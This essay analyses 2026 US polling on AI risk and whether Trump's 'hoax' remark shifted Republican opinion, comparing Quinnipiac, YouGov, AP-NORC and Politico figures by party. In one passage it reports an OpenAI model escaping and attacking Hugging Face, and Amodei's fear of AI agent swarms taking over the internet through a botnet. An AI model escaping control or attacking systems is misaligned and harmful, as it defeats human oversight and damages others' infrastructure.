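On 12 September 2026 the heads of three AI companies said that AI development should slow down. Two days later President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Under the party-cue account, Republicans should then have become less worried, or at least less worried than Democrats. Polls from before and after September can test this, but the views of the two parties' supporters had already started to diverge.

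### The parties before September

From 2021, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to tell Pew that AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. By June 2025 the shares were nearly equal, at 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*. In data that the research organisation Clearer Thinking collected that October, political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern about AI, though conservatives worried slightly less about inequality and discrimination. The full model, which included all the personal characteristics measured, explained only 8% of the variation in concern.

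In 2026 surveys, the gap between the parties on AI depended on the level of concern measured. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 84% of Republicans, 85% of Democrats and 87% of independents thought AI was at least somewhat risky for society, and described AI as a relatively nonpartisan issue. The Quinnipiac University Poll of 1,397 adults in March found that 78% of Republicans and 89% of Democrats were at least somewhat concerned about AI, a gap of 11 points. The gap was wider for strong concern, with 28% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats very concerned, a difference of 21 points.

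The 21-point gap between the parties is too large to be sampling error alone. The poll's margin of error was 3.3 points for the whole sample, and the margin for a group that makes up a share *p* of the sample is roughly 3.3/√*p*. If each party accounts for 30% of respondents, the margin is about 6 points for each party and √(6² + 6²), or about 8.5 points, for the gap between them. The 7-point gap on whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives (59% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans said more harm) is within that margin, so it could be chance.

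Democrats may also have been paying more attention to AI, but that explains very little of the 21-point gap between the parties. In the summer of 2026, 81% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans told the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) that they had heard at least a moderate amount about AI. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 50% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. But the parties differed only a little in how much they said they knew. If knowledge alone determined concern, the poll's figures imply that the gap would be less than two points.

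The change of president is a more plausible explanation. Republicans were more worried than Democrats while a Democrat was president, and this reversed after Trump returned to office in January 2025. People may worry less about a powerful technology when their own party is supervising it. Pew found the parties far apart in 2025 on whether they trusted the United States to regulate AI, and in Quinnipiac's March poll 88% of Democrats but only 59% of Republicans said the government was not doing enough to regulate it. If this explanation is right, the gap reflects opinions of Trump more than opinions of AI and could reverse again under a Democratic president.

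### From a resignation to a "hoax"

Earlier in the week the essay appeared, a researcher resigned from Anthropic and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports the researcher's claim that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone. The researcher gave up a job to speak out, as Geoffrey Hinton had done in 2023.

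Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published his essay on the Saturday. He wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, and referred to a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped and attacked the company Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a swarm of such AI agents could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage (Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Unlike the 2023 extinction statement, which Amodei had also signed, the new warning gave a timeframe, described a mechanism and drew on an actual incident.

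Amodei wanted AI companies to let independent evaluators work inside them, with offices, access badges and company laptops, and Anthropic committed to doing so. The essay also called for democratic governments to agree on safety standards and then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, added that the government should be able to block unsafe models and should stop sales of the most advanced chips to China.

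Sam Altman agreed the same day and said that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. He later explained that pacing AI did not mean stopping it, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", though he was not a disinterested rival, since Anthropic is a major customer for his data centres. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, opposed a coordinated slowdown. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya objected that Amodei's plan would end open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic, the same charge of self-interest that critics had made against the 2023 warnings.

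Trump's "hoax" remark followed on Monday 14 September, and a longer version appeared on his social network, Truth Social, on 19 September. That post listed "the decimation, or destruction, of AI" with Russia, Ukraine and both impeachments as hoaxes by the "Radical Left Dumocrats", and claimed that the AI hoax had started with an attack on data centres (Stan (2026), in *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails*). It also promised an "AI Force" and a new official in charge of AI policy. Like the aprons in the gas stove dispute, the post was an attempt at cultural coding, because it presented worrying about AI to supporters as something the other side did.

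Republicans, however, received conflicting signals. Musk, who had campaigned for Trump in 2024, endorsed the slowdown. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, said that data centre companies had dug their own grave. In November 2025, Tech Brew (2025) had described a growing split between the party's populists and its allies in Silicon Valley. In summer 2025, 99 senators, including nearly every Republican, had voted against a moratorium limiting state regulation of AI, which was one of the industry's main requests. Josh Hawley, one of those senators, had also been attacking AI companies on behalf of working people.

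### Questions asked before and after

Few pollsters asked the same question before and after these events. The Quinnipiac University Poll did, and found almost no change. In March 2026, 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expected more good than harm. In the poll published on 30 September, the figures were 53% and 34%. The share expecting more harm had risen much more between April 2025 and March 2026, from 44% to 55%.

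This is evidence that the September warnings did not greatly change general opinion of AI, but the survey question is a poor test of what Amodei and Trump were arguing about. Somebody can fear a swarm of AI agents and still find a chatbot useful at work. The two parties could also have moved in opposite directions, which the national total would not show.

In November 2023, 43% of 1,989 adults told YouGov they were very or somewhat concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race (YouGov (2023)). YouGov later compared liberals' and conservatives' answers from 2023 with their answers from September 2026.

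| Concerned that AI will end humanity | 2023 | September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 42% | 61% | +19 |
| Conservatives | 45% | 44% | −1 |

Concern rose 19 points among liberals and fell 1 point among conservatives, so the two groups moved 20 points apart. If conservatives had been following Trump's "hoax" remark, their concern should have fallen more.

The party-cue account could still be right in two ways. Liberals may have become more worried in reaction to Trump, who had grown close to several technology executives. Or conservatives might also have become more worried as news about AI got more alarming, had signals from Republican politicians not prevented it. The poll can't show which explanation is right, because nobody knows what conservatives would have thought without Trump.

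The comparison also cannot show that September was the turning point, because the two measurements are three years apart. In a March 2026 YouGov survey, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that a technology would end the human race. The question did not specify AI, but the gap suggests that the parties had started to diverge on extinction at least six months before the essay.

Directly comparing YouGov's May poll with AP-NORC's late September poll would greatly overstate Trump's influence. In May, 68% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats told YouGov (2026) that AI was developing too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports figures of 54% and 76% from the September survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago. Together, the polls seem to show a 14-point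 drop among Republicans and almost no change among Democrats, which is what one would expect if Republicans had listened to Trump.

But YouGov and AP-NORC are different organisations that use different panels of respondents, and only 2% of YouGov's respondents thought AI was developing too slowly, compared with 8% of AP-NORC's. The apparent 14-point drop is also hard to reconcile with the answers to YouGov's question about extinction, on which it was liberals whose views had changed. Nobody can tell how much of the drop was real without a spring AP-NORC survey that asked the same question.

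### Agreement on the danger, disagreement on the response

Most voters in both parties thought the danger from AI was real. In a September Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults, 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity (Goddard 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). Landymore reports that 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters rated the risk as moderate or higher. Overall, 17% were almost certain that AI could wipe out humanity, with no difference between the two groups. Only 26% thought AI leaders were issuing their warnings as a marketing stunt, which is surprisingly few given how little the public trusts those leaders.

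As in March, the gap between the parties was wider over how serious the danger was. From 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). That 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is close to the 21-point gap Quinnipiac found in March in the shares who were very concerned. The polls asked different questions, so they can't be used to measure a change, but they show that a large gap in strong concern existed before Trump said anything about a hoax.

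The table shows the main results by party. Politico's figures compare Harris and Trump voters, so they leave out people who did not vote.

| View | Poll | Democrats or Harris voters | Republicans or Trump voters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety should come before innovation | *Trump and AI* (2026) | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | Politico | 70% | 60% | 10 |
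| Companies should pause AI development | Politico | 58% | 44% | 14 |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| The risks of AI are very serious | YouGov | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| Opposed to building data centres for AI | New York Times and Siena College | 75% | 47% | 28 |
| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI (March) | Quinnipiac | 88% | 59% | 29 |

The parties differ least on broad statements that are easy to accept, and some of the largest gaps are on questions about the government's record or a local building project. Answers to the question about regulation probably reflect opinion of the Trump administration as well as opinion of AI. Even on that question, most Republicans wanted the government to do more than it was doing. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in October found that most voters thought the administration and Congress were not taking AI's risks seriously enough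 and wanted new rules (Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026)).

Support for a pause depends heavily on the other options a poll offers. Politico found that 48% of Americans favoured pausing development. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% chose slowing down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise reports that Americans want development to slow but not stop. Many people who back a pause in a two-way choice may therefore want the slower pace that Amodei and Altman proposed.

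Republicans and Democrats differ more clearly over competition with China than over the danger of AI. Goddard reports that Trump voters in particular wanted to keep America's lead, and that the public overall was split over whether to slow down if it meant falling behind. In the AP-NORC survey, similar shares of both parties said it was very important to keep AI under human control and to protect workers. Republicans put more weight on economic growth and competing with China, and Democrats put more on limiting environmental harm (Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026)).

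China was also Trump's reason for opposing a slowdown. A Republican who thinks AI might be deadly could still oppose one, concluding that America had better build it first. Amodei and Heck seem to have anticipated this argument by combining the slowdown with tighter limits on chips for China. None of these polls tested that combination, so it is unclear whether it would win over Trump voters who oppose a pause.

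People interviewed for the AP-NORC poll expressed both old and new ideas of the danger. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, worried most about losing work to self-driving trucks, and then brought up *The Terminator*, adding that "people relate to that". The public had also not adopted the view in Amodei's essay of who would do the harm. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so by themselves.

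### Data centres and company reputations

People's objections to data centres differ from their fears about AI, although Trump's post treated the two as one campaign. In March, Americans opposed having an AI data centre in their community by 65% to 24%. Of the opponents, 72% mentioned electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise.

The party gap over data centres was one of the largest on any question about AI, but 47% of Republicans still opposed building them in the New York Times and Siena College survey of 1,503 likely voters. The newspaper published that result four days before Trump's post, so it cannot be a reaction to the post. By calling the opposition a Democratic hoax, Trump was telling almost half of his party's voters that they had been fooled, and Abbott's remark suggests that at least one Republican governor saw the risk in that.

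Opinion of the companies had also started to divide by party, though unevenly. In the Axios Harris poll of company reputations, the partisan gap over OpenAI grew from 1 point in 2024 to 12 points in 2026, while the gap over Anthropic was only 1 point. Both companies have issued severe warnings about AI, so the warnings alone can't explain the difference. Anthropic may have avoided a split because fewer people knew enough about it to take a side. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 54% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans said the people leading AI development did not represent their interests, but 56% of Republicans said they didn't know enough to answer.

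### Whether Republicans took the cue

A party cue can work only if supporters know what their leader thinks. *Trump and AI* reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, just after the first "hoax" remark. Among Republicans, 77% approved of Trump's performance as president, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI and 42% were not sure. Asked what Trump put first in AI, 42% of Republicans said innovation, 28% said safety and 30% did not know. More than half therefore either had not noticed or did not accept that their party's leader favoured faster AI development.

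The public also had not come to see AI as one party's issue. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported that voters in the New York Times and Siena poll trusted Republicans slightly more on the subject. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats a significant advantage and found that nearly two thirds of voters favoured regulation. In AP-NORC's poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither party could do a good job. Polls on established party issues rarely disagree this much within a month. These polls most likely disagreed because many people had no firm answer.

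On this evidence, AI danger was not culturally coded by the end of September. A view can mark someone as an outsider only if few people in their own group hold it, but 60% of Trump voters thought there was at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. A Republican who told friends the same would probably have found that most agreed. Kahan's team found a far deeper division over climate change.

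The trend is less reassuring, because liberals and conservatives did not differ on extinction in 2023 but were 17 points apart three years later, and strong concern about AI had become much more common among Democrats. The gap was absent in the months after the first big wave of warnings, so the wording and messengers of 2023 are unlikely to have caused it directly. The change of president, technology executives' closeness to Trump and the fight over data centres all fit the timing better. So far the parties differ mainly on how urgent the problem is and what the government should do about it. A deeper division might begin this way, but parties also differ like this on crime and public debt without either denying that the problem exists.

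An experiment could separate Trump's influence from everything else that happened in September. Researchers could show Republicans and Democrats a statement that AI threatens humanity, attributed at random to Trump, to a leading Democrat or to nobody. They would need to do the same with a statement that America must not slow down. Party endorsements had a strong effect in Little and Nunnari's study, but those endorsements concerned specific ballot propositions. An endorsement might well change Republicans' answers on a slowdown but have much less effect on their belief in the danger, which they can also base on films, news of incidents and what Elon Musk has said.

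Trump changed his message on AI in November. Early that month, according to Reuters, he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave America far behind China. On 19 November Bloomberg reported that he had told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation". AP-NORC finished its interviews on 28 September, so its figures cannot reflect either remark. If Republicans take their view of AI from Trump, they should become more concerned about the danger after November and more opposed to new rules.
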